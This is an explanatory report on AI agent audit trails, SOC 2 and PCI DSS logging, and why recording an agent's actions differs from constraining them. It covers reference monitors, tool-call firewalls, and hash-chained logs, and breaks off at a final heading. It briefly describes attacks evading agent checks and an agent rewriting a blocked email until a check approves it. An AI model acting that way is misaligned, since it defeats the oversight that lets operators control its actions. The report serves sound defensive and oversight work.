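# When generating audit evidence is mistaken for constraining AI behaviour

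## AI agents, audit trails and compliance audits: the background

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things like search a database, edit a file, send a message or make a payment, often without a person approving each step. Organisations that run agents commonly record what the agents do and show the records to auditors, customers and regulators. Suppose a furniture retailer lets an agent answer billing questions, and a customer, Anna Keller, asks for copies of her invoices. The agent searches the customer database, opens Anna's record, and emails the invoices, with her home address and everything she has bought, to Arno Keller, another customer whose name came up in the same search. When Anna complains, the retailer answers that it logged every step, including the search, the record the agent opened, the message, and the time of each.

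That answer has some value, because the retailer can use the log to tell Anna which documents the agent sent, when, and to whom, and to check whether other customers' invoices were sent to the wrong people in the same way. Anna may also want to know what should have stopped the message and whether the agent will do it again. This report examines how far a log helps answer those questions.

Anna's case is invented, but regulators have begun to see real ones that resemble it. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reported Singapore's first AI-related data breach, in which a bad AI prompt led a food company to expose the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers in marketing emails sent in batches of 1,000. That breach did not involve an agent. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) described a case under investigation by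 the Spanish Data Protection Agency, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data, with each step leading to the next.

### How an agent acts, and what its log contains

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside an ordinary program that gives it a list of tools with descriptions. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then produces either another call or a final answer. The agent in the Keller case made three calls: one to search for "A. Keller", one to open a record and one to send an email.

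A log is a stored list of events that a system writes as they happen. With agents, the surrounding program usually writes the entries, one or more for each tool call. An audit trail is a log that somebody keeps so that an outsider can later reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. The entry for the retailer's misdirected email might look like this:

```
time            2026-11-12 09:41:07 UTC
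event           48213-07
agent           billing-agent-3, configuration 5.1
request from    contact form, customer 20817 (Anna Keller)
tool call       send_email
inputs          to: arno.keller@example.com
                attachment: invoices_20817.pdf
authority       rule "billing replies", no human approval needed
origin          server eu-west-2
result          success
previous entry  hash 9f2c41e1
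```

The "authority" line identifies the rule that allowed the agent to send the message without asking anyone. The result is "success" because the mail server accepted the message. The last line holds a hash, a short string that the system computes from the previous entry. If someone alters that entry, the hash no longer matches it. This makes the trail tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect the change, but the hash doesn't prevent it.

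Audit trails vary a good deal in how much they record. ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, warns against mistaking a transcript, which contains only the prompt and the answer, for an audit trail. A trail should also show who or what started the request, which data the system retrieved or refused to retrieve, and whether the requester had a right to that data. It should record which policies and safeguards were in force and which versions of the model, its configuration and its data were in use at the time. The entry above is incomplete by this standard because it does not show whether any check compared the recipient with the owner of the invoices.

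*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), by the Brown University computer scientists Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, proposes a wider definition, in which the trail covers the whole life of a system, from the choice of training data to daily operation, and links technical events with people's decisions. Each approval or waiver of a rule gets its own entry, which records its reasons and scope. In the Keller case, such a trail would also show who at the retailer adopted the "billing replies" rule and which tests they based that decision on.

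Audit evidence is anything an auditor relies on to reach a conclusion, such as logs, screenshots of settings, written policies, test results and interviews with staff. An auditor examining the retailer might see the agent's log, a policy requiring an employee to read it every week, and a sheet with that employee's initials. Two audit regimes that predate AI agents already shape how many companies gather such evidence.

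### SOC 2

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a voluntary standard for service providers that handle other people's sensitive data, according to TechTarget's *What is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)?* The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body of accountants in the United States, developed the standard and writes its criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. AICPA also sets the professional rules for the examinations, but certified public accountants carry them out and issue the reports. The readers are mostly customers, and AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* says the reports give users information they need to assess and address the risks of outsourcing. A buyer will often ask a software supplier for its SOC 2 report before signing a contract.

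A company loosely called "SOC 2 certified" holds an attestation, which is an independent accountant's signed opinion on claims the company makes about itself. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a convenient example because it is online. METR is a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from autonomous AI systems. Its management described the platform on which it runs its evaluations and asserted that its controls were suitably designed. (To auditors, a control is any measure meant to reduce a risk, including measures that only record or review.) Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa, Florida, examined the description and the design under the AICPA's standards, for the security category only, and signed its opinion on 16 December 2025. The firm restricted the report to certain readers: METR's management, users of the platform, present and prospective business partners,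 practitioners who serve them, and regulators. It expects these readers to understand internal control and its limits.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, such as METR's, the auditor judges the design of the controls as of a single date, in METR's case 1 August 2025. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked as described throughout a stated period, commonly several months to a year. Suppose the furniture retailer lists a weekly review of its agent's log among its controls. A Type 1 auditor considers whether the review, as described, suits its purpose. A Type 2 auditor also looks for evidence that employees carried out the reviews during the period.

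### PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets minimum requirements for protecting payment card data. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), founded by the large card brands, writes the standard. The current version, 4.0.1, is PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). In the summer of 2026, the Council began work on the next version with its *Request for Comments*, inviting suggestions on how the standard could support innovation in AI.

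The standard is meant for every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, or could affect its security, including shops, payment processors, banks and many of their suppliers. A company that outsources its payment operations must still make sure that the supplier protects the data. PCI SSC explains that the organisations that manage compliance programmes, rather than the Council itself, decide who must comply. These organisations include the card brands and the acquirers, which are the banks that process card transactions for merchants. Mastercard, for instance, sets its own rules through its Site Data Protection Program. Mastercard's *Semiannual PCI Newsletter* (2024) announced that more companies could qualify for an exemption from validating their compliance. The furniture retailer would therefore learn its obligations from its bank or a card brand.

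The Council approves two kinds of outside firm to check compliance. Qualified Security Assessors examine documents and system settings, watch processes, interview staff, and report their findings in a Report on Compliance. Approved Scanning Vendors scan a company's systems from outside for vulnerabilities. Some companies may assess themselves with a questionnaire instead of hiring an assessor. In either case, the results go into an Attestation of Compliance, the Council's official form. Despite its name, this form is not an accountant's opinion like the one in a SOC 2 report.

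The tenth of the standard's twelve principal requirements, "Log and Monitor All Access to System Components and Cardholder Data", has seven parts.

| Part | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 10.1 | Document its logging policies and procedures, keep them current, follow them, and assign responsibility for them |
| 10.2 | Keep audit logs active on all system components, and capture the events and details that the standard lists |
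| 10.3 | Limit who can read the logs, protect them from modification, back them up promptly to a central place, and use software that raises an alert when existing entries change |
| 10.4 | Review the most important logs at least once a day and the others periodically, and address any anomalies |
| 10.5 | Keep logs for at least 12 months, the latest three of them ready for immediate analysis |
| 10.6 | Keep the clocks of all systems in agreement |
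| 10.7 | Detect, report and respond promptly to failures of critical security systems |

The events listed under 10.2 start with "all individual user access to cardholder data". They also include administrators' actions, access to the logs themselves, failed attempts to gain access, changes to accounts and credentials, the starting, stopping or pausing of logs, and the creation or deletion of files and programs that a system needs to run. For each event, the company must record six details: the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether it succeeded or failed, where it originated, and the data or system affected. The invented entry for the Keller email has all six. If the attachment had contained full card numbers, the retailer could have shown the entry to an assessor as an example of what 10.2 requires.

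The daily review under 10.4 covers all security events and the logs from every system that handles card data, from other critical systems, and from systems with a security function, such as firewalls. It is meant to find "anomalies or suspicious activity". Since 31 March 2025, companies have had to use automated tools for these reviews because, as PCI SSC notes, the amount of log data makes manual review difficult even for one or two systems. For systems outside the daily review, a company decides how often to review logs based on a risk analysis. To check the daily review, an assessor reads the company's procedures, observes the process and interviews the people responsible.

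The Council describes logging and the ability to track users as "critical in preventing, detecting, or minimizing the impact of a data compromise", and adds that without logs the cause of a compromise is difficult or impossible to determine. Limits on access come under other headings, such as Requirement 7, which restricts access to data and systems according to what people need for their jobs.

The PCI SSC plainly had human users in mind when it drafted Requirement 10, whose introduction lists employees, contractors, consultants, vendors and other third parties. Its separate guidance, *AI Principles*, points companies to Requirement 10 for logging and monitoring AI systems. The guidance goes further than the standard by recommending that, where possible, logs let an auditor follow the prompts given to the system and the reasoning that led to its output.

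### Why buyers and regulators ask for agent logs

A company can hold an employee responsible for sending invoices to the wrong customer, but it can't hold software responsible. PCI SSC therefore wants companies to be able to trace each action to the AI system that performed it, and to hold one person responsible for it. It also recommends that each AI system have its own credentials, which the company can track and revoke. If an agent uses an employee's account, its actions appear in the log under the employee's name.

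Investigators also need to know what was running at the time. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer, who complains months later. By then the bank may have changed the model, its instructions and its settings several times. To find out what happened, the bank's staff must establish which version the customer talked to, who approved it, and whether anyone made emergency changes. The researchers write that in many current systems this information is scattered across development tools, configuration files and email threads.

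ISACA also warns that an internal assistant may correctly answer a question about executives' pay using files that the employee who asked had no right to see. Only a record of what the assistant retrieved, and for whom, would reveal the problem, because the answer itself would look normal.

Buyers of AI services share these worries, but a supplier may run the agent and hold its log. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (June 2026) gives auditors procedures for examining organisations that buy AI services. The alliance holds these organisations responsible for controls over the security, privacy and compliance risks of AI within their own operations. The European Union's AI Act also requires automatic logging from providers of high-risk systems.

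The newest guidance for the payment industry makes monitoring more important still. Malone (2026), in *Just Published*, announced a Council supplement on AI system security. It is advisory, and existing PCI requirements take precedence over it. As Pogorelec (2026), in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*, summarised it, a company can have a person approve each task, or let the AI system carry out authorised actions under monitoring, without approving each one. A company that chooses monitoring should define which actions it permits, which still need approval, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse changes. For agents that can read unencrypted card data, the Council wants explicit human approval of any action involving those data. For other actions, a company that chooses monitoring gives up the check before each one and relies more on what its monitoring detects.

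### Three inferences from the record

When the retailer tells Anna Keller that it logged every step, it reports a fact about its records. Listeners may take the statement as reassurance about the agent or about the company, and to do so they need at least one of three further inferences, which people often run together:

- From recording to constraint: because the retailer logs what the agent does, some mechanism changes what the agent does or can do, compared with the same situation without the log.
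- From a clean record to alignment: because reviewers find nothing wrong in the log, the agent is disposed to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has checked.
- From certification to working safeguards: because the retailer holds a SOC 2 report or a PCI DSS attestation, the measures that it described to its auditors protect its customers in practice.

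## What makes a mechanism a constraint

The furniture retailer's log recorded the email to Arno Keller without affecting it. If the retailer had switched logging off that morning and changed nothing else, the agent would still have sent Anna's invoices to Arno. The email would have been stopped if the mail tool had compared each recipient with the owner of the attached invoices and refused to send when they differed.

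A mechanism is a constraint if removing it, with everything else held fixed, would change the agent's actions. This includes actions in situations that haven't come up yet, because a mechanism can limit what an agent is able to do even if the agent never reaches the limit.

"Everything else" includes the people around the agent. If an employee reads the log every evening and switches the agent off when she finds misdirected invoices, removing the log leaves her nothing to read, and the agent keeps running the next day. The log is then one part of a constraint that also includes the employee and the off switch. A tester has to remove overlapping mechanisms together. If the retailer installs two checks that would each stop the email, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a tester who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither does anything.

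Language models make a mechanism's effect harder to test because they can respond differently to the same input. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) instructed three models to require approval before any dangerous action and had them rule on 150 proposed actions, five times each. Even with the models' temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, repeated rulings on the same action agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. A fair test therefore compares how often a behaviour occurs with and without the mechanism, over many runs.

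Jing made such a comparison for a set of checks placed between an agent and a computer's operating system. The benchmark had 313 cases, including ordinary tasks, dangerous operations and attempts to get round the checks. When commands ran directly, 98.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.7% under the full system. Removing only the sandbox, a barrier in the operating system that limits what a program can reach, raised the rate to 30.8%, so the sandbox prevented about 23 percentage points of attacks that the other checks missed. These figures rest partly on a model of how the sandbox would respond. A rerun of 66 attacks on the real sandbox gave nearly the same overall rate, 7.6%, although the results of individual cases often differed.

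The instruction alone did much worse. The three models let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations on which they gave a clear ruling, and one model let through all of them. Jing concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism". An instruction is a constraint if it changes how the model acts, and a model that permits every dangerous operation shows no such change.

A constraint can also stop the wrong things. Jing's full system refused 11.1% of the harmless tasks.

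### Preventive, detective and corrective measures

Auditors commonly sort measures by whether they stop an act beforehand, reveal it afterwards or repair its effects.

| Kind | Example at the retailer | Effect on the email to Arno |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | The mail tool refuses to send invoices to anyone but their owner | The email never leaves |
| Detective | An employee reads the agent's log every week | None, but the employee may find the email within a week |
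| Corrective | The retailer asks Arno to delete the invoices and warns Anna | None, but Arno may do less with them |

All three count as controls in the auditors' sense. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes their internal control standard, known as the Green Book. Its second appendix is titled "Examples of Preventive and Detective Control Activities". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the 2025 revision keeps the Green Book aligned with the framework of COSO, a private body whose model of internal control many companies use. Much the same is true of information systems. The main US catalogue of security controls for federal systems is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-53. O'Reilly's *Comparing the Classes of Controls*, describing an earlier edition, says that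 any control in it can be preventive, detective or corrective, and that many are a mixture.

Auditors have a good reason for using the word "control" so broadly. A weekly reading of the log does reduce risk, because it shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed. But a customer who hears that the retailer "has controls over its agent" may picture something that holds the agent back, even though the statement would be true if the weekly reading were the only control.

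GAO doesn't treat preventive and detective controls as interchangeable. Its revised Green Book, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), emphasises putting preventive activities first. PCI DSS requires both preventive limits on access and detective reviews of logs.

The same measure can detect one act and prevent another. When the employee finds the email to Arno on Friday and switches the agent off, her review comes too late to protect Anna's invoices but in time to protect the next customer's.

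### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out what a preventive mechanism needs more than fifty years ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried about a malicious user, someone who already has access and writes programs to get at other people's data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, built the proposed defence around a reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that carry out this check:

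- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs every time, for every program, including the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it is correct.

The last requirement came from experience with operating systems of the time, which had more than 100,000 instructions. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate anything so large, so he wanted the security functions gathered in a small core that people could examine separately.

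The requirements carry over to the retailer's mail check with little change. The agent must have no way to edit the check or switch it off. Every message the agent sends must pass through it, which is hard to guarantee if the agent can also run commands on a server. The check should also be small, and a few lines of code that compare two customer numbers are easy to test. A second language model that reads each email and judges whether it looks right may catch more kinds of error, but nobody can show that it is correct in the way Anderson meant.

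Anderson treated records under a separate heading, "security surveillance", which covered detecting events, analysing the data and reporting to security staff. He found that the audit facilities of the day, built mostly for accounting, were too inflexible for this purpose. He also called the range of actions to take after detecting an event "a much neglected aspect" of surveillance.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

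Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has the steps so far and the step that the program is about to take. It has no information about the future, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Write P(σ) for "the run σ obeys the rule", where a run is a sequence of steps:

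1. The system obeys the rule exactly when P(σ) holds for each of its runs σ. One can judge every run by itself, without comparing it with others.
2. If P(τ) fails for an unfinished run τ, it also fails for τ followed by any further steps. Nothing the program does later can make up for a violation.
3. If P(σ) fails, it already fails for the first *i* steps of σ, for some finite *i*. Every violation happens at a definite point.

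Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens.

Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to track only whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, then halts the program the next time it tries to send a message. Basin (2012) gives history-based access control, in which permission depends on what a program has already done, as an example of rules in this class.

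For the retailer, the rule could be that after opening a customer's record, the agent may email only that customer. On the morning in question, the monitor allows the search for "A. Keller". It then allows the agent to open record 20817 and notes that the record belongs to Anna. When the agent tries to email Arno, the monitor halts it. The rule meets all three conditions: the run is enough to show the violation, no later apology would undo it, and it happens at the third step.

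Suppose the rule is that every customer who asks for invoices eventually receives them. Anna asks on Monday, and by Friday the agent has sent nothing. If the monitor counts this as a violation, the rule fails the second condition, because the agent could still send the invoices on Saturday. If it doesn't, the rule fails the third, because an agent that never sends them would break the rule, but not at any particular step. Halting the agent would only guarantee that Anna gets nothing. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

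A deadline turns a requirement like "Every customer receives the invoices within two days" into a safety property, because there is a definite moment when it is violated. A monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock. Schneider notes that a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. A log is more useful here than such a monitor, because anyone who reads it on the third day can find Anna's request with no reply after it. The retailer could also build a mechanism that sends the invoices itself when the deadline approaches, but that mechanism would be doing part of the agent's job.

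Some rules about confidentiality fail the first condition. Suppose the retailer wants the agent's replies to Arno not to depend on anything in Anna's record. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have written if the record had been different, which a single run doesn't show. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no email to Arno after the agent has opened Anna's record. This keeps her data out of his inbox but also blocks harmless messages, and in the extreme case a monitor can enforce every safety property by allowing nothing.

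Schneider also warns that a rule against sending covers only the ways of sending that its author has identified, and that a large system may have many, "some obvious and others buried deep". An agent with general-purpose tools has more ways to send than most programs.

### From "the agent is recorded" to "the agent is constrained"

The step from a log to a constraint needs further premises, and there are two ways to supply them. One goes through somebody's response to the record:

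1. The record is complete and true, at least about the act in question.
2. Someone reads it, or a program does, and recognises the act as wrong.
3. The response comes in time to change what the agent does.

The other goes through anticipation and needs a different premise:

4. The prospect of consequences changes the behaviour of the agent, or of the people who build and run it.

Anyone who argues from "the agent is recorded" to "the agent is constrained" needs either the first three premises together or the fourth. The fourth doesn't depend on the first, since a broken camera can deter a thief who believes it works.

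The first three form a chain, so a weakness in one limits what the others can contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log captures 95% of an agent's harmful acts, reviewers recognise half of those, and half of the responses come in time. Logging and review then change the outcome in about 24% of cases. A perfect log would raise this to 25%, whereas doubling the share that reviewers recognise would raise it to 48%. A company that spends its whole budget on better logs may be spending it where it makes the least difference.

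Whether reviewing a record can prevent harm depends on the kind of harm. The retailer's system wrote the entry for Anna's invoices after the message had gone, so no reader of that entry could have kept them from Arno. In the Singapore breach that Chee reported, the company sent its emails in batches. Someone who spotted the fault in the first batch and had time to act before the next could have protected most of the customers.

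### Alerts, approvals, log failures and spending caps

Some common measures, such as alerts, are harder to classify. An alert is a message that a program sends when it finds something suspicious in a log, and by itself it doesn't change what the agent does. If it goes to an inbox that an employee opens on Monday, removing it would make no difference to the agent's actions before then. If it goes to a program that revokes the agent's credentials within a second, the alert and the program together constrain whatever the agent tries after that, but they don't prevent the act that set off the alert.

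An approval prompt makes the agent wait until a person accepts or refuses. If people always accept, the agent does the same things as it would without the prompt, only later, and the company gains a record of who agreed. People are likely to accept everything when there are so many prompts. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a system for running coding agents, analysed 52 real sessions containing 28,087 tool calls. Asking a person about every change would have produced 14,974 prompts, or about 288 per session. A pre-approved list of commands and file locations would have reduced the total to 8,016. The system's own combination of a separate working copy, a sandbox and limited permissions granted beforehand would have reduced it to 315, or about six per session. Few people would read 288 prompts with care, although that is a guess, since these figures are only counts of prompts.

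A long run of acceptances doesn't prove that a prompt is useless, because the agent may have proposed nothing wrong. The retailer could test the prompt by occasionally inserting a request that an employee ought to refuse, such as a message addressed to the wrong customer. If the employee refuses even some of these, the prompt is a constraint.

Some systems have a rule that halts the agent when they can't write to the log. Logging then does constrain the agent, which would otherwise carry on unrecorded. Jing included an unwritable log among the benchmark's deliberately broken set-ups to test whether the system refuses to act when its own safeguards fail. But the rule prevents only unrecorded actions, not wrong ones. The retailer's log was working on the morning of the Keller email, so the rule would have let the invoices go to Arno.

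A spending cap passes the test more easily. Suppose the payment tool refuses any refund that would take the agent's daily total above €500. In a month when refunds never come near that limit, the cap has no effect on what happens, but it still limits what the agent could do. It limits only the amount, though, so the tool would allow a hundred €5 refunds to the wrong customers in a day.

The cap also needs a running total, which many authorisation systems don't keep. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that existing policy engines decide each request independently, so a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies the field's two main gaps as limits on accumulated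 actions and enforcement while the agent is running.

### Checking actions before they run

Researchers have begun to build such enforcement for agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) groups mechanisms by when they operate. Before deployment, developers can "detect" gaps by scanning an agent's code and settings. At runtime, a mechanism can "enforce" rules by intercepting the agent's actions. Afterwards, investigators can "recover" what happened from the surviving evidence.

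The word "detect" can be confusing here, because auditors' detective measures work after the act, whereas these scans run before it. A scan might show that the retailer's mail tool has no approval step, but the agent would behave as before until a developer added one. Of the three groups, only enforcement acts directly on what the agent is doing. Nian and colleagues argue that organisations need all three, because none can meet all five of their conditions for a sound audit alone.

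The evidence on enforcement in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) comes from a program of the same name, which the paper describes as a firewall for tool calls. (It is a different system from Aegis OS.) When the model produces a tool call, AEGIS holds it and extracts all the text from its inputs, including text nested several layers down. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as a database query with a hidden command to delete a table, and then applies the organisation's own rules. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. In each case, it writes a signed entry to a tamper-evident audit trail.

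Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks they had selected, and it blocked all of them before they took effect. It mistakenly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, a rate of 1.2%. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

The 48 attacks show that a program can stop attacks of these kinds in time and with little slowdown, but they don't show what share of attacks AEGIS would stop in practice. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. They weren't a random sample, because the researchers derived them from documented techniques, and the patterns in AEGIS target documented techniques too. Because the code is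 public, attackers can also read the patterns and look for an attack that none of them matches. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss new variants.

The mix of cases also matters. Twenty-two of the 48 were database attacks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). Only two involved sending data out of the organisation, and none fell into a separate category for leaked personal data, although AEGIS has patterns for it.

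In other tests, some attacks succeeded. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on Agent-Sentry, a system that compares an agent's actions with its past behaviour. On two existing benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. On Jing's benchmark of 122 cases designed to get round the checks, 7.7% of attacks succeeded against the full system. The three tests used different attacks, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems, but they make it unlikely that the 100% result would hold more widely.

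The number of false positives also depends on the agent's work. All six were legitimate database queries that contained alternative conditions joined by "OR", a form that attackers also use. An agent that never queries a database might trigger none. The 52 coding sessions in *Aegis OS* averaged 540 tool calls each. In a session of that length, a false-positive rate of 1.2% would mean six or seven mistaken interruptions.

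How well AEGIS meets Anderson's standards depends on the set-up around it. It doesn't defend against calls that an agent makes outside the software it monitors, so an organisation has to close those routes by other means. Nian and colleagues also concede that their evidence comes from tools their own group built, and that independent replication would strengthen it.

Enforcement also produces good records. To decide on a call before it runs, a program needs the tool's name and all the inputs, and it can store them with its decision. A system that compared the recipient with the owner of the invoices would have recorded the result, which the retailer's log entry lacks. It would also have recorded failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites a blocked email and gets the new version approved. An auditor who finds only the second email in the log can't tell that the agent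 had already tried another.

Enforcement is limited to rules that somebody has written in a form a machine can check. "This tool requires prior approval" is such a rule. Nian and colleagues give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as one that still can't be written this way, because what identifies a person depends on context. At the retailer, a rule about recipients would have been easy to write, but nobody had thought of it, and the existing rule allowed billing replies without approval. AEGIS would have needed the missing rule too, since a call that sends invoices to Arno looks much like one that sends them to Anna. A person who reads the log can recognise the mistake without a rule for it, and can then write the rule.

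## Whether the record is complete and true

The retailer's log entry for the email to Arno Keller was accurate about the recipient, the attachment and the time. But it contained only part of what an auditor would need to determine whether the agent had broken a rule, or who had set the agent up to send invoices this way. A record has to meet several separate requirements to be complete and true, and a log can meet only some of them.

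### Five requirements for a usable record

Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor needs from the record before reaching a verdict on an agent's action. Each can fail on its own, as these examples from the retailer show.

| Requirement | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent queried the customer database, but not what it searched for or what came back |
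| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email, but not that a check had blocked an earlier version of it |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rule? | The rule requires prior approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that called an outside service, but not the agent that gave it the task |
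| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure a log's coverage separately from its fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the average share of the necessary details recorded for those actions. A log that names every tool the agent used but omits the inputs and results has full coverage but fidelity close to zero, which makes it nearly useless.

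Gaps in the context are harder to notice. A missing approval step in the log could mean that nobody approved the action or that the system failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may have to log the start and end of each phase to remove this ambiguity, and they treat the problem as unsolved.

The researchers call integrity foundational, because an auditor can't reliably answer any of the other questions from a record that somebody could have rewritten. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. They haven't yet audited a deployed system against all five requirements, so the list is better supported as an analysis of what a verdict needs than as a tested method.

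### When a missing field leaves compliance undecidable

Suppose the retailer has another agent that pays suppliers, and a rule that payments need prior approval. The agent's log has entries like this one:

```
2026-11-12 09:14:02 UTC   pay_supplier   invoice 7731   EUR 1,840.00   success
```

The log has no field for approvals, so the entry for invoice 7731 is the same whether a manager approved the invoice at 09:10 or nobody did. An auditor can't tell from the log which happened.

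Nian and colleagues state the general result as their Proposition 1. Here π is the rule, F is the set of fields needed to check it, and L is the record. Checking the rule against the record gives a result π(L), which is comply, violate, or ⊥ (undecidable). R is the set of all fields in L about the relevant steps, in this case the payments and any approvals. The auditor can decide the question only if R contains every field in F (F ⊆ R). Otherwise, π(L) = ⊥.

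For the payment rule, F contains the payment, its time, the approver, the payment that the approver agreed to, and the time of the approval. The retailer's log records only the payment and its time. Even if the agent makes 50,000 payments in a year and the log has an entry for each, the retailer won't be able to show that anybody approved any of them. Adding the missing fields to the log helps only with later payments.

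Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and the proof depends on what counts as a necessary field. The proposition applies to fields that could change the verdict. If the rule also capped payments at €5,000, a payment of €6,000 would break it with or without approval, so the auditor would not need the approval field in that case.

An auditor may also find the approval elsewhere, for instance in a manager's email. The email then becomes part of the record, and the auditor has to consider who could have written or altered it.

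Even when a log has an approval field, a blank entry for invoice 7731 shows that the payment broke the rule only if the log would have captured any approval given. Zhao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with an invented firm that states, "a person approves every external email". The firm's written policy, which covers emails with attachments, requires a person to approve a permission on a separate authorisation server before the agent sends anything. For one email in March, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no matching permission. That email contradicts the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether that email complied.

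A single proven violation refutes the claim that every email in March complied. To support the claim, the firm needs evidence that it captured all of them and that each one complied.

### How a hash chain works

The retailer's log entry ended with a hash of the previous entry. A log in which every entry after the first has such a link is a hash chain. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to find a different text that gives the same one. With invented and shortened hashes, the agent's three calls in the Keller case would form this chain:

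```
entry 1   search for "A. Keller"       previous: none       hash: 6b07d3aa
entry 2   open record 20817 (Anna)     previous: 6b07d3aa   hash: 9f2c41e1
entry 3   email invoices to Arno       previous: 9f2c41e1   hash: e58a10c4
```

The system computes each hash from everything in the entry, including the previous hash. Suppose an employee wants to hide that the agent opened Anna's record, and changes entry 2 to name Arno's record instead.

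1. The altered entry 2 has a new hash, say 27bb90f5. Entry 3 still contains 9f2c41e1, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.
2. To repair this, the employee puts 27bb90f5 into entry 3. The two entries now agree, but entry 3 has changed as well, and its hash goes from e58a10c4 to c3046d18.
3. If an outside auditor received e58a10c4 on the day of the email, she can compare it with the hash of entry 3 and see that they differ. If nobody outside the company has a copy, the rewritten chain passes every check.

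The employee could also delete entry 3. The two remaining entries would form a valid chain with no email in it, and again only the outside copy of the hash would reveal the deletion.

With a trusted copy of the latest hash, a hash chain proves that the entries up to that point haven't changed since the system computed that hash. Without the copy, it shows only that the entries are consistent with one another. Digital signatures also protect against a forger who lacks the signing key, but the retailer would normally hold its own key.

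Linked hashes are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs, traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Schneier and Kelsey later used hashes to protect log entries written before an intruder takes over a machine.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested which changes a chain reveals in a log of 10,000 simulated events. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to expose them. Committing to the hashes of each batch of 100 events revealed those changes too. Neither method detected a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the history and shows them to different people. To detect forks, the researchers had to publish a hash for each batch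 on a public blockchain.

This protection adds little delay or expense. The full system took about 48 microseconds per event at the median, and the researchers projected that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30. How often the operator publishes matters more. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave an intruder up to 100 seconds of history to rewrite. If the retailer sent the latest hash to its auditor every night, which would cost almost nothing, an intruder could rewrite up to a day of history.

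A company can't get the same assurance by signing its old logs shortly before an audit. As Nian and colleagues point out, a signature can reveal only changes made after signing, and somebody may have altered the entries before then.

### False entries and missing entries

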